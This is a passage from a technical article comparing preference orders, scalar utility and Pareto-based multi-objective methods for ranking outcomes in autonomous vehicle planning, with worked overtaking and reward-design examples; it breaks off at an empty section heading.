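# Preference orders over outcomes in autonomous planning, compared with scalar utility and multi-objective optimisation

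## Outcomes, violation measures and orders

Autonomous planning is the part of robotics in which a machine works out its own next movements. A program called the planner takes an estimate of the surroundings and a goal, searches through candidate plans, predicts where each would lead and passes one to the controls. For a car, a drone or a ship, the candidates usually differ in more than how soon they reach the goal. For example, one plan for a car may pass close to a cyclist, another may cross a lane line and a third may wait behind a parked van. Choosing among them requires a statement of which outcomes are better than others. Researchers write that statement in three main ways: as one number per outcome, as a set of defensible compromises from which someone picks later, or as an order built by ranking the requirements. All three rely on a few definitions from order theory, the branch of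 mathematics that studies rankings.

### What the planner chooses between

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks complete outcomes, called realisations. A realisation is the trajectory of the self-driving vehicle together with the trajectories of everything around it. The definition includes the surroundings because the same plan can be harmless or deadly depending on what other people do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example in which a car drives past a group of pedestrians at a steady 15 m/s. If they all stay on the pavement, the car's collision score is 0. If one of them steps into the road, the same plan leads to a different realisation with a score of 225, the square of the speed at impact.

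The vehicle controls only its own part of a realisation, so in practice a planner has to rank plans without knowing which realisation will follow. If the planner can predict the surroundings exactly, each plan leads to a single realisation, and ranking plans is the same as ranking realisations. The basic definitions are easiest to understand in this case.

A rule is a function r that gives each realisation x a non-negative number r(x), the degree to which x violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. Besides legal requirements, rules can cover harm to people, uncomfortable jolts and needlessly long routes.

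The choice of violation measure affects how a car behaves when it cannot avoid breaking a rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. The obvious measure is 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise, but this gives a car that must briefly exceed the limit no reason to slow down again, because its score is already 1 and cannot get worse. Their improved version counts the time spent above the limit, and a further one multiplies that time by how far the top speed exceeded 45 km/h. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone still has a reason to brake.

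In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) build the score in stages. They measure violation at each instant for one road user or road feature, combine these measurements over the whole trajectory, then combine the results for all the road users and features that the rule covers. The combining step can be a maximum, a sum or an integral over time. With a maximum, passing ten pedestrians too closely scores the same as passing one at that distance, and with a sum it scores ten times as much. Some measures are simpler. The score on "stay in lane" can just be the furthest distance the car strays into the next lane, such as 1 m.

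### Why "satisfy everything" is an incomplete instruction

An engineer could try to avoid ranking outcomes by requiring the vehicle to comply with every rule. Much of the work on formal specification starts from this requirement. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) surveys methods that generate robot behaviour from requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in lane" or "eventually reach the goal". The basic problem in the survey is to find a behaviour that is guaranteed to satisfy the specification. A second version also optimises an objective function, and a third maximises the degree of satisfaction instead of treating satisfaction as a hard constraint.

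The basic version fails when no available plan complies with every rule, which happens often on the road. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit on which most people drive at 80 mph. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with the traffic may each raise the risk of an accident. Xiao and colleagues describe a pedestrian who walks into the car's lane. The car can then no longer meet all three of its requirements, which are to avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed. They consider it reasonable for the car to avoid the collision and give up one of the other two, but a rule to comply with all three does not express that preference.

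Censi and colleagues therefore use no concept of infeasibility at all. Every outcome that could happen gets a score, including the terrible ones, because a moving vehicle has to do something. In one of their experiments the planner believes that two vehicles have suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, approaching at 1 m/s. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs almost 13 m to stop even if the others stand still. Every option ends in a collision. The options still differ in the expected speed at impact, and when the planner counted only that, it preferred to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the swerve left more distance for braking. (Many people would object to that choice. The authors themselves went on to change it by treating collisions differently according to fault.)

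The rule "satisfy everything" also fails in the opposite case, when several plans comply fully, because it gives the planner no way to choose between them. In both cases, the planner needs a ranking of outcomes.

### An overtaking manoeuvre

A small example from Censi and colleagues shows how the rankings differ. A car approaches an obstacle in its lane and has four representative trajectories. In trajectory a, the obstacle blocks the car. Trajectory b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Trajectories c and d cross the lane boundary and leave enough clearance, and d is longer than c. On the first three rules, a score of 1 means a violation and 0 means compliance, though a practical system would use continuous measures.

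| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane crossing | Lack of clearance | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 53 |

The metre values are illustrative because Censi and colleagues give only the order of the lengths, from a (shortest) to d (longest). No trajectory complies with all of the first three rules, so requiring full compliance would rule out every trajectory.

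### Pre-orders, ties and gaps

The notation x ≲ y means that x is at least as good as y. The smaller side is the better one because violations are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the usual way to derive the other comparisons from this relation. If x ≲ y holds and y ≲ x does not, x is strictly better, written x < y. If both hold, x and y are equally good. If neither holds, they are incomparable.

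A pre-order is a relation ≲ that is reflexive (x ≲ x for every x) and transitive (x ≲ y and y ≲ z together imply x ≲ z). For example, "is no longer than" is a pre-order on the four trajectories. Each trajectory is no longer than itself, and since a is no longer than b and b is no longer than c, a is no longer than c.

Seemingly reasonable ways of comparing outcomes can break transitivity. Suppose an engineer treats lengths that differ by one metre or less as equal. If a, b and c are successive lengths one metre apart, a ties with b and b ties with c, yet a can be strictly better than c, so the relation is not a pre-order. Preferring whichever outcome does better on more rules can even produce a cycle. With violation scores of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), where lower is better, the first outcome beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A planner with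 such preferences has no stable choice, and one that replans many times a second might keep switching. The encyclopedia's classic example is a stamp collector with cyclic preferences who pays 10 cents for every swap and can go on paying forever. Critics reply that this depends on her always being willing to pay for the next swap, but cyclic preferences are of little use for choosing even when no money is involved.

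A pre-order is total when x ≲ y or y ≲ x for every pair x and y. The lane-crossing column alone gives a total pre-order in which a and b tie at 0, c and d tie at 1, and each of a and b is preferred to each of c and d.

A partial order is a pre-order in which two different items never tie. The lane-crossing ranking is therefore not a partial order, since a and b are different trajectories that tie. "Is no longer than" is one on these four trajectories, because no two of them have the same length. (The "partial" allows for gaps but does not require them.)

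Incomparability and indifference both leave the planner without a preference, but they differ when one of the two items improves slightly. Suppose b and c are equally good, and a new version of b is half a metre shorter but otherwise identical. The new version is strictly better than b, so by transitivity it is also strictly better than c. If b and c are incomparable instead, the shorter b can remain incomparable with c, because it still passes too close to the obstacle and c still crosses the line.

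The encyclopedia distinguishes three possible reasons for such a gap. There may be one right answer about b and c that nobody has yet worked out. Several answers may be acceptable, and people have yet to settle on one. Or the two drawbacks may be incomparable, as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Lane lines and clearance seem comparable, but a gap in a specification does not show which reason applies.

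### Two orders on lists of scores

The product order, also called the Pareto order, compares outcomes rule by rule, with x ≲ y when x violates no rule more than y does. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the strict form, in which one path dominates another if no component of its cost is larger and at least one is smaller. Trajectory c dominates d because they agree on three rules and c is a metre shorter. Trajectories b and c are incomparable because b is better on lane crossing and c is better on clearance.

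The lexicographic order compares two outcomes on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* illustrates the consequence with two goods, where no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first. If the rules are ranked blockage, lane crossing, clearance, length, the trajectories rank b, c, d, a from best to worst. If lane crossing and clearance swap places, the ranking becomes c, d, b, a.

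The table shows which trajectory is strictly better in each pair.

| Pair | Product order | Lexicographic, lane before clearance | Lexicographic, clearance before lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | incomparable | b | b |
| a and c | incomparable | c | c |
| a and d | incomparable | d | d |
| b and c | incomparable | b | c |
| b and d | incomparable | b | d |
| c and d | c | c | c |

An outcome is best if it is at least as good as every other available outcome. It is non-dominated if no available outcome is strictly better. Under the product order, a, b and c are all non-dominated and none of them is best. Even the blocked trajectory a is non-dominated, because it is the shortest. Under a total pre-order the two notions coincide, because every pair is comparable, so an outcome with nothing strictly better must be at least as good as all the others. The difference is easy to miss in the technical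 papers. For example, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) calls a policy optimal when no other policy is strictly better, so there can be several optimal policies that are not ranked against each other.

A refinement of an order adds comparisons without overturning any. In Censi and colleagues' definition, a second pre-order refines a first if every x ≲ y in the first also holds in the second, and every x < y in the first is still strict in the second. Both lexicographic columns refine the product order because they keep the only comparison it makes, c over d. An order that put d above c would not be a refinement. The two columns rank b and c in opposite ways, which is possible because the product order does not compare that pair.

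Refinement is also a safe way to complete an incomplete order, because any outcome that is non-dominated under the refined order is also non-dominated under the original. If another outcome were strictly better under the original order, that preference would carry over, and the chosen outcome would be dominated under the refined order. Wongpiromsarn uses this fact to turn an incomplete ranking of rules into a complete one before starting to compute.

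### Three views of how to rank outcomes

Scalar utility assigns each outcome a single number, often a weighted sum of its violations, and the planner looks for the plan with the best number. In multi-objective optimisation, the planner computes the plans that are non-dominated under the product order, and someone chooses among them afterwards. In the preference-order approach, people rank the rules by priority in a structure called a rulebook. This ranking induces a pre-order on outcomes, which the planner uses to compare plans and which may leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable.

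The orders differ in how much of the ranking must be fixed before the planner runs, and in who fixes it. In the overtaking example, a weighted sum fixes all six pairs, so whoever sets the weights also decides between b and c, perhaps without knowing it. The product order fixes only c over d and leaves a person or another program to decide among a, b and c later. Censi and colleagues give blockage the highest priority and length the lowest, and do not rank lane crossing against clearance. Their order fixes four pairs and leaves b incomparable with both c and d. They propose setting the priorities that concern safety and liability through national and global regulation, after public debate, and letting manufacturers decide most of the rest.

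## The case for one utility number per outcome

The car in the overtaking example has to take one of its four trajectories, although the order that Censi and colleagues chose does not compare b with c or d. A record of what the car did in every such situation would amount to a ranking of all the options. Some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, on that view, completeness holds automatically for any agent that cannot avoid choosing. A moving vehicle is such an agent, so its preferences would be complete.

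Most philosophers reject that view, according to the same entry. They treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may have no judgement about some pairs. Most decision theorists still want incomplete preferences to be extendible, meaning that someone could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity. A supporter of the single number can accept all this and argue that the gaps will be filled anyway when the car moves, so people might as well fill them beforehand, where others can inspect the result. Censi and colleagues partly follow this approach, since in their design process developers resolve the ambiguities in a rulebook until they have a total order for the planner to use.

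Gaps in a preference order can also lead a planner to a bad result through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose its current plan is c. It may switch to b, because b is not worse than c, and then to d, because d is not worse than b, even though d is strictly worse than c. A planner can avoid this by keeping a record of the plans it gave up and rejecting anything worse than them, but a planner that compares single numbers doesn't need that record.

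### Which orders one number can represent

A cost function f represents an order if x ≲ y holds exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y). Economists usually maximise a utility instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

Every total pre-order on a countable set of outcomes has such a function. To build one, we number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, give the nth outcome a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and define f(x) as the sum of the weights of all outcomes strictly better than x. If x ≲ y, every outcome better than x is also better than y, so f(x) ≤ f(y). If x < y, the sum for y also includes the weight of x, so f(x) < f(y). Because the order is total, these two facts are enough to show that f represents it. The overtaking example has only four outcomes, so both of its lexicographic rankings have a cost function.

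A preference order on an uncountable set may have no utility function. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that the lexicographic order on the plane has none. For example, suppose each outcome is a pair (s, t), where s is the violation of the more important rule, t is the violation of the less important one, and both can be any non-negative real number. No utility function represents the order that compares outcomes by s first and uses t only to break ties.

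1. For each s, the outcome (s, 0) is strictly better than (s, 1), so f(s, 0) < f(s, 1). The numbers between these two values form an interval, one for each s.
2. If s is smaller than s′, then (s, 1) is strictly better than (s′, 0), because the first rule decides. The whole interval for s therefore lies below the interval for s′, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number. Picking one from each gives a different rational number for every s.
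4. There are uncountably many values of s and only countably many rational numbers, so this is impossible.

A total pre-order has a utility function exactly when some countable set of outcomes is dense in it, meaning that whenever x < y, the set contains a z with x ≲ z ≲ y. This condition goes back to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu. The lexicographic order on the plane has no such set, so it has no utility function. The condition matters less for a planner, because a computer stores only finitely many different violation scores and some cost function exists for any total order on them. Usable weights that imitate a strict priority may still be hard to find.

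If some outcomes are incomparable, a single number per outcome cannot represent the preference order, even on a small set. Any two real numbers can be compared, so f always gives either a strict preference or a tie. In the overtaking example, b is incomparable to both c and d. Treating both pairs as ties would require f(b) = f(c) and f(b) = f(d), and therefore f(c) = f(d), but c is strictly better than d. Any cost function for the four trajectories must therefore rank b strictly above or below at least one of c and d.

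### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A planner seldom knows which outcome will follow, so it chooses among lotteries, which are plans that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. Numbers that only record the order of outcomes don't help it choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two fifty-fifty lotteries, one over outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 and one over outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's average to 5, above the first's 3.

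The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when averaging is legitimate. They began with a person's preferences among lotteries and set four axioms. In the notation used here, with A, B and C as lotteries:

- Completeness: A ≲ B or B ≲ A, for every pair.
- Transitivity, as in any pre-order.
- Continuity: if A ≲ B ≲ C, there is some probability p at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
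- Independence: A ≲ B holds exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A, for every C and every positive probability of getting A or B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function f on outcomes such that A ≲ B exactly when the expected value of f under A is no higher than under B. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The rule that people ought to minimise an average follows from the axioms, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

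Continuity also provides a way to measure f. Let arriving on time cost 0 and a serious crash cost 1. Suppose the specification's writer is indifferent between arriving ten minutes late for certain and a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the crash and an on-time arrival otherwise. Arriving ten minutes late then costs 0.000001. The ratio of the two costs is the largest crash risk the writer would accept to avoid the delay, and other people can compare it with accident statistics.

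Continuity is the axiom that people who care about safety most often resist. Many say that no probability of death is small enough to accept for $10. The encyclopedia answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of a fatal accident. Driving is a clear case of this. Anyone who sends a car out accepts some small risk of a death in return for getting somewhere, and if every such risk outweighed every benefit, no car would leave its parking space. (Without continuity, expected costs become lists of numbers that people compare lexicographically.)

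The argument for the independence axiom is that two lotteries should differ in value only where their results differ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. But people break the axiom, and many of them see nothing wrong with it afterwards. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so by independence the two answers should match. A specification writer who shares these preferences cannot express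 them as an expected cost over amounts of money.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, name two practical advantages of expected utility. People can state it without knowing how the environment behaves, because it concerns outcomes and not the means of reaching them. It also gives reliable comparisons between suboptimal plans, which are usually the ones engineers have to compare in practice.

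### Why sums suit planning and learning

The theorem provides one number for a complete trajectory. Planners gain a further advantage if that number is a sum of costs over the steps. Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the vehicle is in some state and takes an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state and adds a cost. A policy is a function that picks the action in each state. If V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, then

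V(s) = the minimum, over the available actions, of (cost of the step + expected V of the next state).

Dynamic programming solves this equation by working backwards from the goal or by repeatedly improving a guess, so the planner never has to list whole trajectories. This works because V(s) contains everything about the future that matters now. If two partial plans bring the car to the same place at the same speed, with costs of 12 and 15 so far, whatever comes next adds the same amount to both, so the planner can discard the second. Under the product order, if one partial plan had crossed a line and the other had passed too close to a van, the planner would have to keep both. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also notes that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so the planner doesn't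 need to randomise or consult the past.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, depends on the same structure. After each step, the program receives a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed, and it adjusts its policy to increase the total. Averaging the totals from several sample drives gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected total reward, which the program can use to check whether a change helped.

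### When a reward function is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. The hypothesis is not unconditionally true. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest step. In one counterexample with two states and two actions, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in the two states. No reward for individual steps achieves this, because whether an action is good in one state depends on what the policy does in the other. The paper also provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward exists for a given task and construct it if so.

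Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions. They start from preferences over probability distributions on histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then enough to guarantee a kind of reward, defined as the change in utility at each step. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

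A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the factor must be the same for every pair of histories. Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility u with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

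where r(t) is the reward for the step and h is the rest of the history. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and γ = 1 gives a plain total.

The fifth axiom excludes some natural driving rules. One of the speed-limit measures in the previous section multiplies the time above the limit by the largest excess. One second at 20 km/h over the limit scores 20, and so do two seconds at 10 km/h over. If each follows ten seconds at 10 km/h over, the first history scores 11 × 20 = 220 and the second 12 × 10 = 120. Adding the same beginning to two equally good histories made one much worse than the other, so no Markov reward based on the current speed alone can reproduce this rule. The usual remedy is to enlarge the state. If it also records the time spent speeding and the top speed so far, a reward for each step can express the rule, but there are many more states to search.

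Other popular objectives break the original four axioms. In a constrained Markov decision process, the planner minimises one expected cost while keeping others below fixed limits. Bowling and colleagues show that this can violate both independence and continuity. For example, suppose a car should arrive as fast as possible while spending no more than 5 seconds above the speed limit on average. Plan A takes 100 seconds with 4 seconds of speeding, plan B takes 90 seconds with 8, and plan C takes 100 seconds with none. A beats B because B breaks the limit. But a coin flip between B and C averages 95 seconds with 4 seconds of speeding, so it is allowed and beats a coin flip between A and C, which averages 100 seconds. This violates independence, because mixing A and B with C in the same proportion reversed the preference. A defender of the single number can reasonably count this against the constraint,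 since a hard limit on an average leads to odd choices near the limit.

Abel, who worked on the proof, and colleagues have since drawn a more cautious lesson from the theorem. They stress that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must obey all five axioms, including completeness, so anyone who thinks that happiness and justice are incomparable cannot encode that belief in a reward. They recommend staying open to other ways of stating goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that the way Bowling and colleagues connected preferences over policies with preferences over outcomes is one natural choice among several. They also suspect that the field chose its assumptions partly to keep computation simple. Even so, much of the newer theory still assumes a complete ranking. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences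 depend on everything that has happened so far, but its first axiom still requires a complete and transitive order.

The theorem is conditional, so it cannot show that a car's specification should be a single number. But someone who objects to a scalar reward in principle has to reject one of the axioms or one of the assumptions about what goals are. It is not enough to say that driving is too complicated for one number. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Having several objectives does not rule out a scalar reward if the preferences among their combinations obey the axioms, although finding the number is difficult in practice.

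### Weights as exchange rates

The most common way to calculate an outcome's utility number is a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. In the overtaking example, the weights are 10 for a blockage, 5 for a lane crossing, 5 for a lack of clearance and 1 for each metre of length. The table shows the totals with these weights and with the weight for each metre raised to 20.

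| Trajectory | Total at 1 per metre | Total at 20 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| a (blocked) | 65 | 1015 |
| b (stays in lane, passes too close) | 56 | 1025 |
| c (crosses the line) | 57 | 1045 |
| d (crosses the line, longer) | 58 | 1065 |

With the first set of weights, the car takes b. The penalty for b's lack of clearance equals the penalty for c's lane crossing, so a one-metre difference in path length decides whether the car passes too close or crosses a line. Raising the clearance weight from 5 to 7 brings b's total penalty to 58, and the car takes c instead.

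With the second set of penalties, the car takes trajectory a, which is blocked, instead of b, which gets past the obstacle. The two differ only in the blockage, which has a penalty of 10, and in b's extra metre of length, which now has a penalty of 20. The choice switches when the penalty per metre is 10.

Each ratio of weights is an exchange rate. At a weight of 1 per metre, the car will detour up to 10 metres to avoid a blockage, and at 20 per metre it will detour up to half a metre. People can set these rates by accident. If an engineer changes the length measurement from metres to centimetres but leaves its weight at 1, each metre adds 100 to the total, and the car takes the blocked path again, with a total of 5015 against 5105 for b. Leaving out a rule also sets a rate, because it gives the rule a weight of zero.

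A utility function does not have to be a weighted sum. It can penalise the second metre of detour more than the first, or penalise speeding more near a school. The weighted sum is popular because it is simple and because, with positive weights, it never selects a dominated trajectory. However, it can miss some Pareto-optimal trajectories whatever the weights.

Explicit rates are useful because anyone can test them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, surveying 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examining ten closely. For nine reward functions, they could compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

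They then applied the continuity axiom to all nine. For each reward function they calculated the probability of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked, and converted it into kilometres per collision. For instance, suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 10 and a crash halfway scores −90. Driving breaks even at nine successes per crash, which is one collision every 95 km. To demand a million kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to lower the crash score to about −1,000,000. None of the nine functions required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, by the researchers' rough estimate. The most cautious function would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where road-safety standards do not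 apply.)

These results count against the weights researchers chose, not against using a single number, since a larger crash penalty would pass both tests. A large penalty may teach a learning program never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest raising it gradually during training until it reaches its true value. The eight research teams that described their design process to them had all written a linear reward function and adjusted it by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that researchers give too little attention to designing rewards and resolving conflicts between objectives. Weights tuned this way depend on the learning program and the test scenarios, and they can give a collision a weight that nobody on the team would defend.

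## The case for computing the set of Pareto-optimal plans

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to tuning weights until the behaviour looks acceptable, partly because an engineer who stops at the first version that seems good enough doesn't know how much better an untried version would have been. They point to two studies of the same wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two objectives and found controllers that beat those of the first.

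They also object that the wrong people end up deciding. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir's dam gates decides how much flood risk to accept in return for irrigation water, and they think a government should make that decision. A single number also makes behaviour hard to explain. If someone asks why a household robot broke a vase, a program with one objective can report only that swerving would have lowered its score by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the importance given to avoiding the dog.

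Their alternative is to keep the violations separate, compute every plan that a sensible person might want, and choose afterwards. This is compatible with utility. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) assume that the final choice always applies some utility function, even if it exists only in the chooser's head. They argue that people find it much easier to pick from actual plans than to put weights on hypothetical trade-offs.

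### Plans with a list of costs

A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same states, actions and probabilities as an ordinary one, but each step adds a list of costs, one for each objective. A policy's value is therefore a list, (V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vᵢ is the expected total of the ith cost. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

If someone always prefers less violation of one rule when nothing else gets worse, a planner can offer them only the policies on the front without knowing their other preferences. For any policy outside the front, some other policy is at least as good on every rule and better on at least one, so the person would prefer the other policy. Hayes and colleagues still advise against automatically computing the whole front, because it can be very large and people often know something about the final choice that would shrink it.

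### When the choice has to wait

Researchers usually give three situations in which it makes sense to compute a set of plans.

The first is that the weights are unknown when the planner runs. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that has to balance delays against pollution. Economists can put a price on both, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and replanning every morning may take too long. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of plans that includes a best plan for every possible price, and look up the right one each day.

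In the second, the weights change while the system is in use. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a new government may have different priorities from the last one. A program trained for the old priorities performs badly while it adapts, whereas one that already has a suitable set of policies can switch to another. The program doesn't need to store each policy separately. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), for example, trains a single neural network to produce policies along the whole Pareto front.

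The third reason is that people can choose by looking at the plans. A committee may disagree about the scenery that a new railway line would spoil, or be unable to put a number on it, but its members can still vote on finished plans. Looking at the results can also reveal a missing objective. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a city computes plans for its traffic lights, sees on a map that pollution is high around a school, and adds a separate objective for places like that. Choosing well from a large set is difficult, and *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that help, such as visualisation and searching the set for patterns.

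A moving car fits the first two situations better than the third. It can't show its passenger three ways around a parked van and wait for an answer. People can inspect the plans for typical scenes before the car goes on sale, but on the road a program has to make the final choice.

### What a weighted sum misses

A coverage set contains at least one best plan for every utility function the chooser might have. If that function is certain to be a weighted sum, it is enough to compute a convex coverage set, which contains a best plan for every choice of weights. This set can be much smaller than the Pareto front, because some Pareto-optimal plans are not best for any weights.

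Suppose three plans for a car violate two rules by (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are Pareto-optimal. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums of violations are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The first and last sums add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, and no choice of weights makes the car choose the moderate compromise, (6, 6).

On a graph, the straight line between the two extreme plans passes through (5, 5), and (6, 6) lies on the worse side of it. A middle plan at (4, 4) would have won for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. Researchers call a Pareto-optimal point supported if it is best under some weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. Unsupported points are common when the choices are discrete. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that they may be the majority in problems with whole-number variables.

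A weighted sum can also miss Pareto-optimal plans in simple navigation problems. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned paths around two obstacles, with short length and distance from the obstacles as the objectives. The weighted sum found only a small part of the Pareto front, and adjusting the weights more finely could not recover the rest. The trade-off between length and distance is not convex because a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and moving a path gradually from one side to the other would take it through the obstacle.

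If only averages matter, a planner can avoid the problem by mixing plans. Flipping a coin between (0, 10) and (10, 0) gives average violations of (5, 5), which is better than (6, 6) on both rules. Alternating between the two plans on successive days has the same effect in the long run. Roijers and colleagues use this to show that a full Pareto set is needed in only one case.

| What people know about the final choice | Random choice allowed | Random choice not allowed |
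|---|---|---|
| It will use a weighted sum | convex coverage set | convex coverage set |
| It will prefer less violation, but perhaps not by a weighted sum | convex coverage set, plus random mixtures of its plans | one plan for each point on the Pareto front |

The coin flip is a poor way for a vehicle to choose a plan if people care about each drive as well as the average. Every drive violates one of the rules by 10, and someone who wants to avoid violations that large would rather have (6, 6) on every drive. Roijers and colleagues likewise think it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin.

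### Scoring a plan by its worst violation

The weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarisation, scores a plan by its largest weighted violation:

score = the maximum, over all rules i, of wᵢ · vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the violation of rule i. With equal weights of 0.5, the three plans score 5, 3 and 5, so the middle plan wins. It wins for every w between 0.375 and 0.625.

Every Pareto-optimal plan minimises the weighted maximum of the violations for some choice of weights. If the plan has positive violations v₁, …, vₙ and each weight is 1/vᵢ, the plan scores exactly 1. Another plan can score 1 or less only if it violates no rule more than this one does. It would then have the same violations or dominate this plan, and no plan dominates a Pareto-optimal one. (If some violations are 0, we can measure all of them from a point slightly below zero.) Wilde and colleagues also add a very small multiple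 of the sum of the violations to the score, to break ties between plans such as (6, 6) and (6, 3), which have the same maximum under equal weights.

Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, work out how badly a weighted sum can do as a substitute for the weighted maximum. With n rules and the same weights for both, the plan with the best weighted sum has a weighted maximum at most n times the lowest possible one, because the largest of n non-negative numbers is at most their sum, and their sum is at most n times the largest. In the example, the weighted sum picks a plan with a weighted maximum of 5, compared with 3 for the middle plan. If the middle plan were (5.1, 5.1), the ratio would be 1.96, almost the limit of 2.

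The weighted maximum also has drawbacks. Apart from the small tie-breaking term, it depends only on the worst weighted violation, so with equal weights it ranks (6, 6) above (6.1, 0). Most people would accept a 0.1 increase in one violation to eliminate the other.

The weighted maximum also can't be added up over the steps of a drive. Suppose plan X violates two rules by (3, 0) in the first step and (0, 3) in the second, while plan Y violates them by (2, 2) in each step. The totals are (3, 3) for X and (4, 4) for Y, so X is better on both rules. With weights of 0.5, the weighted maximum of the totals is 1.5 for X and 2 for Y. But a planner that scores each step separately and adds the scores gets 3 for X and 2 for Y, so it picks Y, the dominated plan. Ordinary dynamic programming therefore no longer works, and finding the best path on a graph becomes much harder.

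The three-plan example is an argument only against weighted sums, though it is sometimes used against giving each outcome a single number. The weighted maximum also gives each outcome a single number, and it chooses the middle plan. A stronger argument for computing the Pareto front is that a person who doesn't yet know which of the three plans they prefer needs to see (6, 6) on the list.

### Offering a short list

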